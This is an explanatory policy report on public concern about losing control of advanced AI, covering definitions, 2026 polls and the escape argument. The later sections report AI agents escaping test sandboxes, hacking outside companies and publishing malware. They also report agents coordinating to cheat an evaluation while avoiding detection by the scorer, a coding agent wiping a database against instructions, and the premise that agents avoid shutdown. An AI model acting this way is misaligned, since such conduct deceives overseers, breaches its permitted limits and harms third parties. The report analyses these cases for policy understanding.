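# Policy responses to public concern about losing control of advanced AI

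## What losing control of AI means, and how it became a policy question

In the debate about artificial intelligence (AI), loss of control means that AI systems act outside anyone's control and people cannot readily correct or stop them. The concern is about as old as computing. Alan Turing, Norbert Wiener and I. J. Good all raised it, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review that governments initiated at a 2023 summit. In 2026 the concern reached a mass audience and prompted new proposals in the US Congress, after AI systems broke out of test environments at two leading companies and employees of those companies said publicly that they feared where the work was heading. People use "loss of control" for several worries, and a policy that addresses one may not address the others.

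### Frontier models, agents and alignment

The systems in question are general-purpose models, programs that write text and computer code, interpret images and do many other jobs. The most capable of these at a given time are called frontier models. Developers train a model rather than writing rules for its behaviour. They build a large network of simple connected units, feed it enormous amounts of data, and let an algorithm adjust the strength of the connections when the output is wrong. The finished model stores these strengths as billions or trillions of numbers. Nobody can read the numbers the way a programmer reads code, and Bengio and colleagues judge that current techniques for explaining a model's output are unreliable.

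An AI agent takes a series of actions towards a goal with little human direction. It might create files, use websites, run commands or hand parts of the job to other agents. A chatbot's bad advice usually does harm only if somebody follows it, but an agent may act before anyone checks what it is doing.

Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. This is difficult partly because training rewards something measurable, which is rarely exactly what people want. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that their answers were correct, but did not make the answers more accurate. A system can also learn the wrong goal from a sensible reward. Other researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored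 it and went to the old spot. Neither failure requires malice or consciousness in the machine. Alignment is also relative to particular people, so a model that does exactly what its user wants may still endanger others.

### A narrow definition and a broad one

Bengio and colleagues reserve "loss of control" for severe cases, in which one or more general-purpose systems operate outside anyone's control and "regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible". Three conditions would have to hold together. The system would need capabilities that could undermine oversight, such as concealing what it does or carrying out long plans. It would have to tend to use them that way. And people would have to have put it somewhere it can do damage, for example with access to a power grid or a cloud computing platform. They concluded that systems at the time lacked the capabilities, but their evidence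 dates from before December 2025 and so doesn't cover the break-outs of July 2026.

The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (general-purpose AI) (2025) sets a much lower bar, since its wording does not require the loss of control to last. Companies that sign it promise to assess and reduce a list of risks, including "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model".

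A real case shows how much the definitions differ. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the research organisation Apollo Research, cite a coding agent that wiped an entire production database despite an explicit instruction to change nothing. The case arguably meets the EU definition because users could not reliably direct the agent, but it does not meet the international one because they easily regained control. Stix and colleagues used the 2025 edition of the international report, whose definition required "no clear path to regaining control" and left it unclear whether cases where recovery was possible but ruinously expensive would count. The 2026 definition includes such cases.

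One paper proposes a scale for loss of control, based on how much harm it causes and how hard it is to contain. A *deviation* causes some harm and is fairly easy to contain. *Bounded* loss of control causes great damage and is hard, but possible, to contain. *Strict* loss of control is total and permanent, as in human extinction. The paper sets the upper limit for a deviation at about $1.4 billion in economic damage, a threshold adapted from a US government assessment of national-level emergencies.

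The scale is useful, but it rests on little evidence. Stix and colleagues found 40 scenarios of lost control in 130 works, and only 12 were concrete enough for a cost estimate. Four of the 12 end in extinction. The researchers also used one cost estimate to measure both how severe a scenario is and how long it lasts, so a short disaster and a long one with the same cost look the same on their graph.

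The definition of losing control can affect when a company's legal duties begin. Duties that begin only when control is past recovery come too late to be useful. But if every program that fails to follow instructions triggers them, officials will receive a stream of minor reports, and Stix and colleagues worry that such "crying wolf" would breed scepticism about real loss of control. A definition in between, under which control is lost when people cannot *readily* correct or stop the system, catches serious incidents while people can still respond, though "readily" is somewhat vague.

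### Misuse, malfunction, concentrated power and lost jobs

Two questions separate loss of control from most of the harms that people confuse with it. Is the AI doing what somebody wants it to do? If not, can people stop it and repair the damage? Take four cases:

- A criminal gang has a model write ransomware. This is misuse, harm done by people who use AI for their own ends. The model is under control, and the wrong people have it.
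- The coding agent wipes the database. Nobody wanted that, but its users could halt it easily, so it is an ordinary malfunction.
- A company uses models that obey it faithfully to gain a hold over a government that voters cannot loosen. This is concentration of power, which the EU code mentions separately from loss of control.
- A publisher stops hiring junior writers because a model does the work. This is job loss, and the model is performing as its owner hoped. Bengio and colleagues report early signs of falling demand for junior staff in some occupations, writing among them.

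Loss of control would be something like an agent copying itself onto computers its developer cannot reach and continuing to work there. OpenAI's agents, which broke out of a test environment in July 2026, fall somewhere between that and the database case. Nobody had asked them to attack other companies, but OpenAI could still suspend its tests.

These categories can overlap. Someone might deliberately instruct an AI system to escape oversight, in which case misuse causes the loss of control. The two questions also leave out passive loss of control, which Bengio and colleagues distinguish from the active kind described so far. In the passive kind, people rely on AI for so many decisions that their own control wears away. This is often called gradual disempowerment, the loss of human influence in small steps as firms and states come to depend on AI instead of people. It could happen even if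 every system involved worked as intended.

### Control over AI and control over one's own life

Much of the public argument is instead about whether people feel in charge of their own work and lives. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Americans Want to Feel in Control of AI* (2026), a commentary on polling, begins with Formula 1 drivers who complain that AI now helps decide how their engines deploy power. The drivers have less control than they want, though no AI has escaped human control. The commentary also describes focus groups in which young Americans worried that AI shifts power from workers to employers, and reports that 86 percent of business leaders say full ownership and control of the AI they use should be a priority.

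*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, a definition that covers this second sense. Control in this sense requires the ability to choose and revise goals, a working loop of sensing, deciding and acting, enough capacity to deal with obstacles, and subordinate parts whose goals fit those of the whole. AI can damage any of these without taking charge of anything. A town whose main employer automates its offices has lost some of its power to plan its future, even if every AI model the employer uses works as instructed. Conversely, people might keep control over what they care about, such as a reliable food supply, without directly controlling the AI systems around them.

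This definition is so broad that it gives regulators little to enforce, and Chin and colleagues accept that loss of control in their sense has existed for a long time. Bengio and colleagues treat people's capacity to form and act on their own goals separately, as "human autonomy". The broad definition is more useful for interpreting what people say. A voter who wants humans to stay in control of AI may be asking for an off switch, or for a say in whether a machine takes over their job. These concerns need different policies, because neither an off switch for a runaway agent nor unemployment benefit addresses both.

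### How the question reached politics

Interest in the off-switch kind of control had risen and fallen before 2026. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, published an open letter that urged AI companies to pause their largest experiments and asked whether humanity should risk losing control of its civilisation. That May several hundred well-known figures signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. By the Paris summit of early 2025 policymakers had moved on. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) welcomed the change, arguing that nearer harms were more urgent and that there was no evidence of AI agents coming close to doing AI research even at a technician's level. The second premise became harder to defend a year later, when Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential*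 that models produced most of the code at major AI companies. It is still possible to argue for putting nearer harms first without that premise, but the case is weaker. Some in Washington had also kept pursuing the subject. In 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill, which Stix and colleagues cite, that would have the Department of Energy evaluate how likely loss of control is.

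By mid-July 2026, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were converging on outside testing of their models, while the Trump administration, though publicly opposed to regulation, had already improvised some twice out of fear of cyberattacks. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked at least two companies, and about a week later Anthropic reported break-outs of its own. On 28 July staff of the leading companies asked the US government to help build the means of slowing AI development in case it became necessary (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, conceded that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*,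 2026), and on 6 September its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, endorsed both voluntary slowing and binding rules. Two days later Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic. At about the same time, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a bill to ban superintelligence, meaning AI that clearly outperforms the best humans at nearly all mental work, and Representative Ted Lieu pressed Republicans to take up his bill requiring developers to be able to shut their models down, as TheWrap reported.

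Coxon's posts on the social platform X reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to *‘Gambling with our lives’* (Huamani, 2026). He was 27 and had spent three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, working on pretraining, the initial and most computation-heavy stage of building a model. In a passage quoted in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (Axios, 2026), he wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that many executives soften this for the press but admit to fear in private. He said that staff at OpenAI had not taken in the stakes, and that those at Anthropic had but were "locked in a race to get there first", according to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026).

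The researcher called the companies' safety work inadequate for the pressure it was under, and he argued that private companies should not decide alone whether to build such systems. He did not call the safety work fake, as Stanciuc (2026) points out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. He had worked at Anthropic for four months, and he said in an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had not seen it compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He feared that a company under pressure to race would have to cut corners later.

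This testimony was about motives and pressures and revealed no new hazard. It carried weight because colleagues who stayed agreed with it. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10 percent and said the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. He thought the risk from present models was low but worried about AI that improves itself. Samuel Marks, another team leader there, wrote that researchers have only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior".

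Sceptics have long suspected that AI companies talk up the danger to make their products seem all-powerful. That fits Coxon poorly, since he left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested, though he still holds equity in OpenAI. A better objection is that Hubinger's figure is one person's judgement. It resembles the results of a 2022 survey, in which the typical machine learning researcher gave a 5 percent chance of extinction or something similarly severe, and 10 percent when the question named loss of control. But these are all opinions rather than measurements, even though they agree. Fortune (2026) complained that such posts leave the public anxious and "unsure what to do next".

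### What the proposed responses are for

The proposed policies address different problems. Slowing or stopping development is meant to address the race between companies. If each company keeps going for fear of a less careful rival, a rule that binds them all removes that reason. Pacing would deliberately slow the growth of capabilities, a pause would halt development of more capable models until a stated condition is met, and the Sanders–Casar bill would permanently prohibit superintelligence. Testing and licensing address a different problem, which is that developers largely judge the safety of their own models. Both would have outsiders examine models, and licensing would also require official approval to train or release one. Liability would give developers a reason to prevent harm because they would expect to pay for it.

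Income support, help for displaced workers and public shares in AI wealth address the other sense of control. They are meant to help people who lose jobs or bargaining power to AI, and would do nothing about an agent that no one can switch off. Paying closer attention to public opinion addresses the question of who gets to decide. Coxon's point that companies should not decide alone has force even for someone who finds his fears exaggerated. But acting on it requires knowing what the public wants, and which kind of control people mean when they ask for it.

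## What the public fears, and what polls can show

Most Americans worry about AI, and most want the government to act. Several polls found this in September 2026, after OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed their break-outs and around the time Coxon resigned. The polls are weaker evidence of which policy people would choose, and weaker still of whether anyone would change their vote over the issue.

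### The polls of September 2026

The most direct measure of fear for human survival comes from Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September. Seventy-three percent of American adults were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival (38 percent very concerned and 35 percent somewhat concerned), while a quarter were not. When asked to choose between two dangers, 52 percent worried more about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33 percent worried more about autonomous AI agents doing the harm. People who worried more about misuse may still take the threat from runaway agents seriously.

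Quinnipiac found that 86 percent supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 9 percent opposed it. The word "independent" may have raised support, since 74 percent had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Quinnipiac also asked which of four options for the pace of development came closest to people's view of what American AI companies should do. Thirty percent chose stopping development of powerful AI systems until their safety can be evaluated, and 47 percent chose slowing down. The remaining 23 percent picked one of the other two options or gave no answer.

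The AP-NORC Center, a joint venture of the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, interviewed 2,140 adults on 24–28 September, with a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points. Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports that 64 percent thought AI was developing too quickly and 8 percent too slowly. Democrats were more likely than Republicans to say it was developing too quickly (76 percent to 54 percent), but the parties were much closer on human control. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports that about 8 in 10 adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control. About as many gave the same rating to protecting workers, but only about half did for promoting innovation, and slightly fewer for competing with China.

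Some people have both kinds of control in mind, over AI and over their own working lives. Ron Theusch, a truck driver from rural Minnesota whom the Associated Press interviewed for the same story, put job losses first, including his own, and pictured driverless lorries on the motorway day and night. He also brought up the *Terminator* films. He said of AI in general, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it".

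In Politico's September poll of more than 2,000 adults, about two thirds saw at least a "moderate" chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity, and 17 percent were almost certain of it, according to Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*. The word "terrified" in the headline goes beyond the result, because Politico measured how likely people think disaster is, not how they feel about it. Only 26 percent considered AI leaders' warnings a marketing stunt. In the same month, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people, but that Americans want to slow development rather than stop it.

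### Whether concern is growing

Tracking opinion over time requires asking the same question repeatedly, and few pollsters have a long series on AI. Quinnipiac has repeatedly asked whether AI will do more harm than good in people's day-to-day lives. Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reported that 55 percent expected more harm in March 2026, up 11 points from April 2025. In September the figure was 53 percent. The rise therefore came before the break-outs, and the figure hardly changed after the events of the summer. These polls give no sign that public concern jumped in July, though fear of extinction could have grown without affecting answers about daily life.

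Gallup (2026) found that 27 percent of Americans trusted businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly, down from 31 percent in 2025. Trust had risen gradually over the previous two years and remained somewhat above its 2023 and 2024 levels. The drop was sharpest among adults under 30. Before that decline, in a 2024 Pew Research Center survey, 58 percent said the government had not gone far enough in regulating AI and 21 percent said it had gone too far, according to *To AI or Not To AI?* (Bevan, 2026).

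Combining results from different pollsters gives a false trend. In March 2026, 57 percent told Blue Rose Research (2026) that AI was moving too fast. The figure was 71 percent in a May Economist/YouGov poll, reported in Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026), and 64 percent in a September AP-NORC poll. But Blue Rose offered "not sure" as an answer, and 15 percent chose it. Among those who gave an opinion, 67 percent said "too fast" (57 out of 85), close to the AP-NORC figure.

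### Seven countries and a trade-off

Most of these questions let people say they want everything at once, but Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, used an experiment that made people choose. The survey company Dynata conducted it in December 2025 with 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States, at least 2,000 in each country, with quotas for age, gender and education.

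The method is a conjoint experiment, in which people compare invented proposals whose features vary at random. Each person saw two proposals for regulating AI side by side, chose one, and rated both on a scale from 1 (strongly oppose) to 7 (strongly support). The proposals differed in three ways:

- The purpose was to strengthen either people's safety against AI harms or technological innovation in AI.
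- Either government authorities or technology firms would develop the rules.
- The rules would apply at either the national or the international level.

Everyone made nine such choices, three each about AI in the workplace, policing and warfare, after reading a short account of the benefits and risks in each field. Because the features vary at random, the researchers can average over a proposal's other features to see how much one feature affects the choice.

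Respondents chose proposals for safety 12 percentage points more often than proposals for innovation. That gap was about four times the gap for either of the other features, where respondents leaned towards governments over firms and towards international over national rules.

The 12-point gap understates the preference for safety, because in about 43 percent of pairs both proposals had the same purpose, so purpose could not affect the choice. If *m* is the share of all safety proposals that won, and *p* is the share that won against an innovation proposal, then *m* = 0.43 × 0.5 + 0.57 × *p*. A 12-point gap puts *m* at about 0.56, so *p* is about 0.61. Safety proposals therefore won about six in ten direct contests with innovation proposals, which is a clear majority but well below the 8 in 10 Americans who call human control very important when the question involves no trade-off.

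The preference for safety was strongest in the United Kingdom, Germany and the United States and modest in India. Chinese respondents also leaned towards safety, but the result was not statistically significant (p = 0.072), so the paper's statement that citizens in all seven countries put safety first is a little too strong. The other two preferences varied more. Brazilians slightly preferred rules written by technology firms, and Indians and South Africans had no clear preference between firms and governments. People in five countries favoured international rules, but in the two leading AI powers, Chinese respondents preferred national rules and Americans had no clear preference.

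People who saw AI as risky or unpredictable, or who expected it to affect them personally, cared more about safety. Left–right ideology made no difference, but AI regulation may still be a partisan issue in some countries. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli, 2025) analysed telephone interviews with 1,506 people aged 14 and over, which the German federal government's press office had commissioned in June 2023. It found that support for legal requirements on AI depended strongly on political alignment and on whether people thought existing regulation was adequate. The German study measured political alignment by voting intentions in one country, while Lundgren and Tallberg used views on income equality, public ownership and government responsibility across seven.

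Neither study measures concern about losing control of AI separately. "People's safety against AI harms" could mean anything from biased policing to extinction. The German questionnaire did include the statement "I fear AI will become uncontrollable", but when the researchers sorted people's own explanations of their fears, they put losing control, autonomy and freedom in one category. That category combines the fear of uncontrollable AI with the fear of having less say over one's own life.

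### One pause, two results

The AI Policy Institute, which polls on AI to inform policymakers, surveyed 1,007 likely voters on 10–11 June 2026. Its report, *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), gives a clear example of how a question's wording can affect the answers. Two questions included a pause, worded as a ban on AI systems more powerful than today's until research proves them safe, but each paired it with different alternatives.

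A pause won by 63 percent to 17 when the alternative was no regulation, with users responsible for anything illegal, but lost by 21 percent to 66 when the alternative was mandatory safety and security standards, including guardrails to prevent AI from evading human control.

Support could fall by 42 points without anyone being confused or changing their mind, because a voter who likes standards best, a pause second and no regulation least would consistently give both answers. A campaigner for a pause could truthfully cite the first result and an opponent the second, but only the two together show how people rank the options. The institute reads the 63 percent more as a rejection of no regulation than as a call for prohibition, and that seems right.

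Other polls fit the pattern. Data for Progress asked more than 1,300 likely voters about the Sanders–Casar bill, and 68 percent supported it, including 63 percent of Republicans, according to the progressive news site Common Dreams. The bill combined a temporary pause on advanced AI with a permanent ban on superintelligence, so the poll can't show how many voters would support either measure alone. A survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), which organised the open letter of 2023, found that just under two thirds of adults supported an immediate pause. Nearly three quarters of the same adults supported slow, heavily regulated development, so more than a third must have backed both.

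| Poll | What people chose between, or were for or against | Support for a pause |
|---|---|---|
| Data for Progress, September 2026, in Common Dreams | A pause combined with a permanent ban on superintelligence: for or against | 68% |
| Future of Life Institute, October 2025 | An immediate pause until safety is proven: level of support | Just under two thirds |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | A temporary ban, or no regulation | 63% |
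| Politico, September 2026, in Landymore | An outright pause, or continuing for the sake of the benefits | 48% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | Stopping until safety can be evaluated, slowing down, or two other options | 30% |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | A temporary ban, or mandatory standards | 21% |

The samples and dates differ, so small gaps between the rows mean little. Still, support is lowest in the two rows where people could choose a milder restriction. Most Americans seem to want AI developed more slowly and under stricter rules, and roughly a fifth to a third prefer a halt even when a milder restriction is available.

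### Easy agreement and missing costs

Some people tend to agree with whatever statement a pollster gives them. Survey researchers call this agreement bias, and it inflates support when a question presents a statement without an opposing view. The AI Policy Institute's highest figures all come from such questions. Eighty-six percent agreed that the most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed "off switch", and 82 percent agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control over it.

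A third statement, with 84 percent agreement, had the further problem of combining two claims. Its full wording, in the AI Policy Institute's (2026) question-by-question tables, is that there is "a serious risk of losing control of these systems" and that Congress should ensure the risk is addressed. Someone who thinks the risk is small but worth a hearing in Congress could not answer accurately. The three statements also followed questions that mentioned cyberattacks, bioweapons and nuclear attacks. Fox News warns in the notes to its own AI poll that question wording and order "can influence results", and they probably did here.

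Support was lower when the institute presented supporters' and critics' arguments side by side. Sixty-five percent supported a formal safety review of advanced models before release, and 59 percent supported government safety testing. The drop from 86 percent to 59 doesn't measure agreement bias, because an off switch may be more popular than a government test. A pollster could measure this bias by giving half the sample the opposite statement, for example that developers should not have to guarantee an off switch, and checking whether about as many people disagree with it as agree with the original.

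The experiment by Lundgren and Tallberg is a partial check on whether people tend to say yes to any proposal. Participants rated even the less popular kinds of proposal above the midpoint of the scale, which may reflect either broad support for regulation or a habit of saying yes. But they still favored safety when choosing between two proposals, which that habit can't explain.

The institute's question about an off switch also mentioned no mechanism, price or loss of performance, so it is hard to see why anyone would oppose one. Quinnipiac did better by telling respondents that safety standards might slow AI development. But most Americans think AI is developing too fast, and for them a slower pace is a benefit rather than a drawback.

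*Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) describes a Fox News poll from December 2025 in which 8 in 10 registered voters favoured a careful approach to manage potential risks, and 2 in 10 preferred rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China. This is a harder question because falling behind China might be a drawback of caution, though the word "careful" makes the first option sound better. None of these polls asked people whether they would accept higher taxes or a later cure for a disease in exchange for safer AI, and support under those conditions is unknown.

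Even the verb in a poll question affects the result. Quinnipiac's 73 percent were concerned that AI "could potentially" threaten human survival, which is easy to agree with. The Hill's *Most in new survey say AI could threaten humanity* reported an earlier Quinnipiac poll in which people had to choose whether AI *will* threaten humanity or help it, and 54 percent chose the threat. Some of the difference may be a real change in opinion over time, but the two numbers are not directly comparable.

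### Loosely held opinions and uneven samples

People's views on AI seem unsettled, since their answers to polls appear to shift a lot with small changes of topic. In March 2026, Blue Rose asked voters about the future development of AI and found 44 percent optimistic and 41 percent pessimistic. Two months later, YouGov asked about AI's effects on society and found 25 percent optimistic and 51 percent pessimistic. Opinion is unlikely to have moved that far in two months. More probably, many people have both hopes and fears about AI, and the question brings one or the other to mind.

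Politico's figures suggest something similar. If about two thirds of adults see at least a moderate chance that AI destroys humanity and only 48 percent would pause development, then at least 18 percent see that chance and still don't back a pause. Perhaps they think a pause would fail or would let China take the lead. Or perhaps they chose "moderate chance" as a mild option from a list, and it isn't a belief they would act on. Politico's questions don't show which explanation is right, and the difference matters to anyone who reads the two-thirds figure as a mandate.

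Poll results also depend on how respondents are recruited. AP-NORC uses a probability-based panel, which means NORC invites people at random. The AI Policy Institute and Blue Rose use online panels, and the institute describes its own as opt-in, meaning that people volunteer. Weighting can give a volunteer sample the right mix of ages and past votes, but it cannot correct for whatever made those people volunteer. The institute's stated margin of error of 4.2 points does not account for any resulting bias.

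Differences in sampling may explain why polls disagree about whether younger or older people worry more about AI. The AI Policy Institute found that concern rises steeply with age, from 41 percent of voters under 35 to 73 percent of those 65 and over, and Blue Rose also found that young adults were more hopeful. AP-NORC found more concern among people under 30 than among people over 60. The questions were not identical, so sampling may not fully explain the disagreement, but AP-NORC's result deserves more trust because it comes from a probability sample.

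Even so, pollsters with different methods and sponsors all find more worry than enthusiasm. In an NBC News poll of 1,000 registered voters in early March 2026, 57 percent said the costs of AI outweigh its benefits and 34 percent said the opposite (The Washington Times, 2026). The direction of opinion is well established, though any particular percentage may depend on the question asked.

### Runaway AI, jobs and electricity bills

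The public also worries about AI's effect on jobs. The March edition of the same series, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), found that seven in ten Americans think AI will cut jobs, with Generation Z the most pessimistic. That share is close to the 73 percent who were concerned about human survival in September. Fewer people worry about their own jobs. In the earlier Quinnipiac poll that The Hill reported, only 24 percent of employed people were concerned that AI might replace their jobs. These polls measure expectations and don't show whether AI has actually reduced employment.

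Data centres, the warehouses of computers that train and run AI models, provoke the most practical opposition. In Quinnipiac's March poll of 1,397 adults, 65 percent opposed building one in their community. Seventy-two percent cited electricity costs and 64 percent water use, according to Texas Scorecard's *Poll Finds Americans Are Increasingly Opposed to Data Center Construction*. Few people seem to object to data centres because they fear AI itself. RealClearPolling's *Plurality of Americans Want Data Center Construction Halted* describes a poll in which 14 percent gave negative views of AI as their top concern, while 18 percent cited water and 18 percent energy.

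One result seems to contradict this. The AI Policy Institute asked voters to choose between banning local data centres and allowing them with no AI-specific rules, and 57 percent chose the ban. When the data centres came with guardrails for their AI systems, only 38 percent did. The one-third drop may overstate how much of the opposition was about unregulated AI, because the guardrails included job protections such as worker retraining, and the options left out electricity and water, the two things opponents mention most. A fairer test would add a promise of stable electricity bills. In March the White House announced that companies including Amazon, Microsoft and OpenAI had made a similar promise, pledging to build their own energy infrastructure so that households would not pay for it. The pledge may calm opposition to data centres, but it does not affect whether anyone can switch off an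 AI agent.

Political scientists use the term "salience" for how much an issue matters to people compared with other issues, especially when they vote. A person can be very concerned about AI but not think about it when voting. Importance ratings like AP-NORC's do not measure salience, because a respondent can call every issue on the list very important. The AI Policy Institute's finding that 74 percent expect AI to become a more important political issue does not measure it either, because it records a prediction about politics. Pollsters usually measure salience by asking people to name the country's biggest problem without giving them a list, or to rank AI against prices, health care and immigration.

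Candidates' behaviour is a rough guide to what moves voters, and it suggests that local opposition to data centres may matter more than concern about AI itself. Axios' *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI* (2026) reports that Democrats seen as contenders for the presidency in 2028 avoided taking a position on Sanders's call to pause AI, while midterm candidates of both parties were quicker to embrace ideas such as a pause on data centres. Axios attributes this to voters turning sharply against the projects, and cites a Fox News poll in which 70 percent opposed a data centre in their community. Mike Rogers, the Republican nominee for the Senate in Michigan, backed a one-year moratorium on new data centres. Voters who care about AI also have no obvious party to reward. In the AP-NORC poll, 23 percent trusted the Democrats more on the issue, 21 percent trusted the Republicans more,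 and 39 percent said neither could be trusted to do a good job.

A candidate can still take up both causes. William Lawrence won the Democratic nomination in Michigan's 7th congressional district partly by addressing fears about data centres. After Coxon resigned, Lawrence called for a pause on both data centre construction and the development of AI models.

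## The argument that advanced AI could escape human control

The usual argument that people could lose control of AI has five premises:

1. Developers will build AI agents that are highly capable and work largely on their own.
2. Training does not reliably give these agents the goals that developers intend.
3. For many goals, an agent does better if it keeps its resources and avoids shutdown.
4. People may not notice or correct a failure in time.
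5. Competition pushes companies to press ahead anyway.

Even if all five claims are true, loss of control is likely but not certain. An agent with the wrong goal is a nuisance as long as people can switch it off. It becomes dangerous when avoiding shutdown would help it achieve its goal and nobody notices until late. Gradual disempowerment is a separate argument because it doesn't require an agent that resists people.

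Until 2026, most of the evidence came from small experiments. The break-ins that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that summer added evidence from real systems. This new evidence supports some of the argument's premises much better than others.

### The break-ins of 2026

In early July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents through a test of hacking skill. Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sealed environment. Some of the tasks were accidentally impossible, and agents stuck on them started looking for ways to cheat. About 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers.

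These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Two of the three investigators work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and the third works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts, each recording what one agent did and the reasoning it wrote as it worked.

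Wijk and colleagues found that within hours the agents had a cheat that would have earned them passing marks on the test. They held back from using it because they expected the automatic scorer to read their transcripts and disqualify them, although OpenAI's version of the test made no such check. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. Early accounts, such as Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, had said that they broke in to steal the answers.

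Anthropic then searched its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), which it published on 30 July, describes three cases in which its Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during hacking exercises. The company later found a fourth. The instructions in all four exercises said the model had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. In the worst case, a model called Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that 15 real systems installed, and then got into a security company's database. In August, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported a separate case. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, and the model used it to take unauthorised actions.

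In *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, published in Lawfare a week after OpenAI's announcement, Klonick (2026) argued that self-serving hype was steering regulators towards the wrong fixes, and that the lesson of these events was not that AI had gone rogue. The investigators' report, published a month later, weakens her claim about rogue AI, since hundreds of agents had joined a project that no person had set them. It doesn't affect her claim about hype, because a company can exaggerate a real incident for its own purposes.

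The report also lacks evidence where the argument most needs it. The seven questions that OpenAI and the investigators agreed on did not cover whether the behaviour belonged to a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, or how training had produced the behaviour. OpenAI could remove confidential material, but the investigators say they noted any removal that was important to their conclusions. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. Platformer points out that no American law required OpenAI to make this much public.

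### Capable agents that work alone

In some fields the first premise is now hard to dispute. Anthropic's incidents involved runs of 10 to 34 hours of active work without human input. At OpenAI the agents organised themselves. One sent hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those on the message board while it was active, and the recipients often passed parts of the work to others. Wijk and colleagues think the group reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached. The agents also wasted effort and had disputes, and by 13 July they had still not found a general way to fool the scorer.

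Company publicity is weaker evidence. *Did Google's AI agents really build an operating system for $916?* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) examines Google's announcement that a team of agents had built an operating system from a single prompt. The prompt was many thousands of lines long, and Google did not release the prompt, the code or the logs. Rabanser and colleagues still accept that there is growing evidence that agents can work for very long periods on certain kinds of task with little or no human help.

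That concession is notable because two of its authors, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, are the best-known critics of the idea that AI will escape control. *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) compares AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world without becoming anything like a separate species. They mean "normal" as a description of AI today, a prediction about the foreseeable future, and advice on how to treat it. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they call the essay the most influential thing either of them had done.

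Their main argument is that AI will take effect slowly, because a new method has to become a product and organisations then have to change how they work before the product has much effect. A critical review, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, says they consider superintelligence "incoherent as usually conceptualized" and expect control to stay mostly with people and organisations, with controlling AI becoming a growing share of human work. They also doubt that capabilities can leap ahead suddenly. According to *Six principles for thinking about AI risk*, which summarises their views, they expect that progress will often require real-world data, which is slow and expensive to gather.

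Slow adoption is a good reason to doubt that AI will take over the economy in a few months, but it is less reassuring about agents inside an AI company, which don't need customers. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, were running in a test, and the model behind most of the activity had never been released.

Milton Mueller, who studies internet governance at the Georgia Institute of Technology, makes a more basic objection in the *Journal of Cyber Policy*. He argues that a machine cannot have "general" intelligence, and that policymakers who plan for it are planning for a myth. He may be right about the concept, but the argument that AI could escape human control does not depend on it. An agent that is excellent only at hacking, planning and persuasion could still undermine the people who oversee it.

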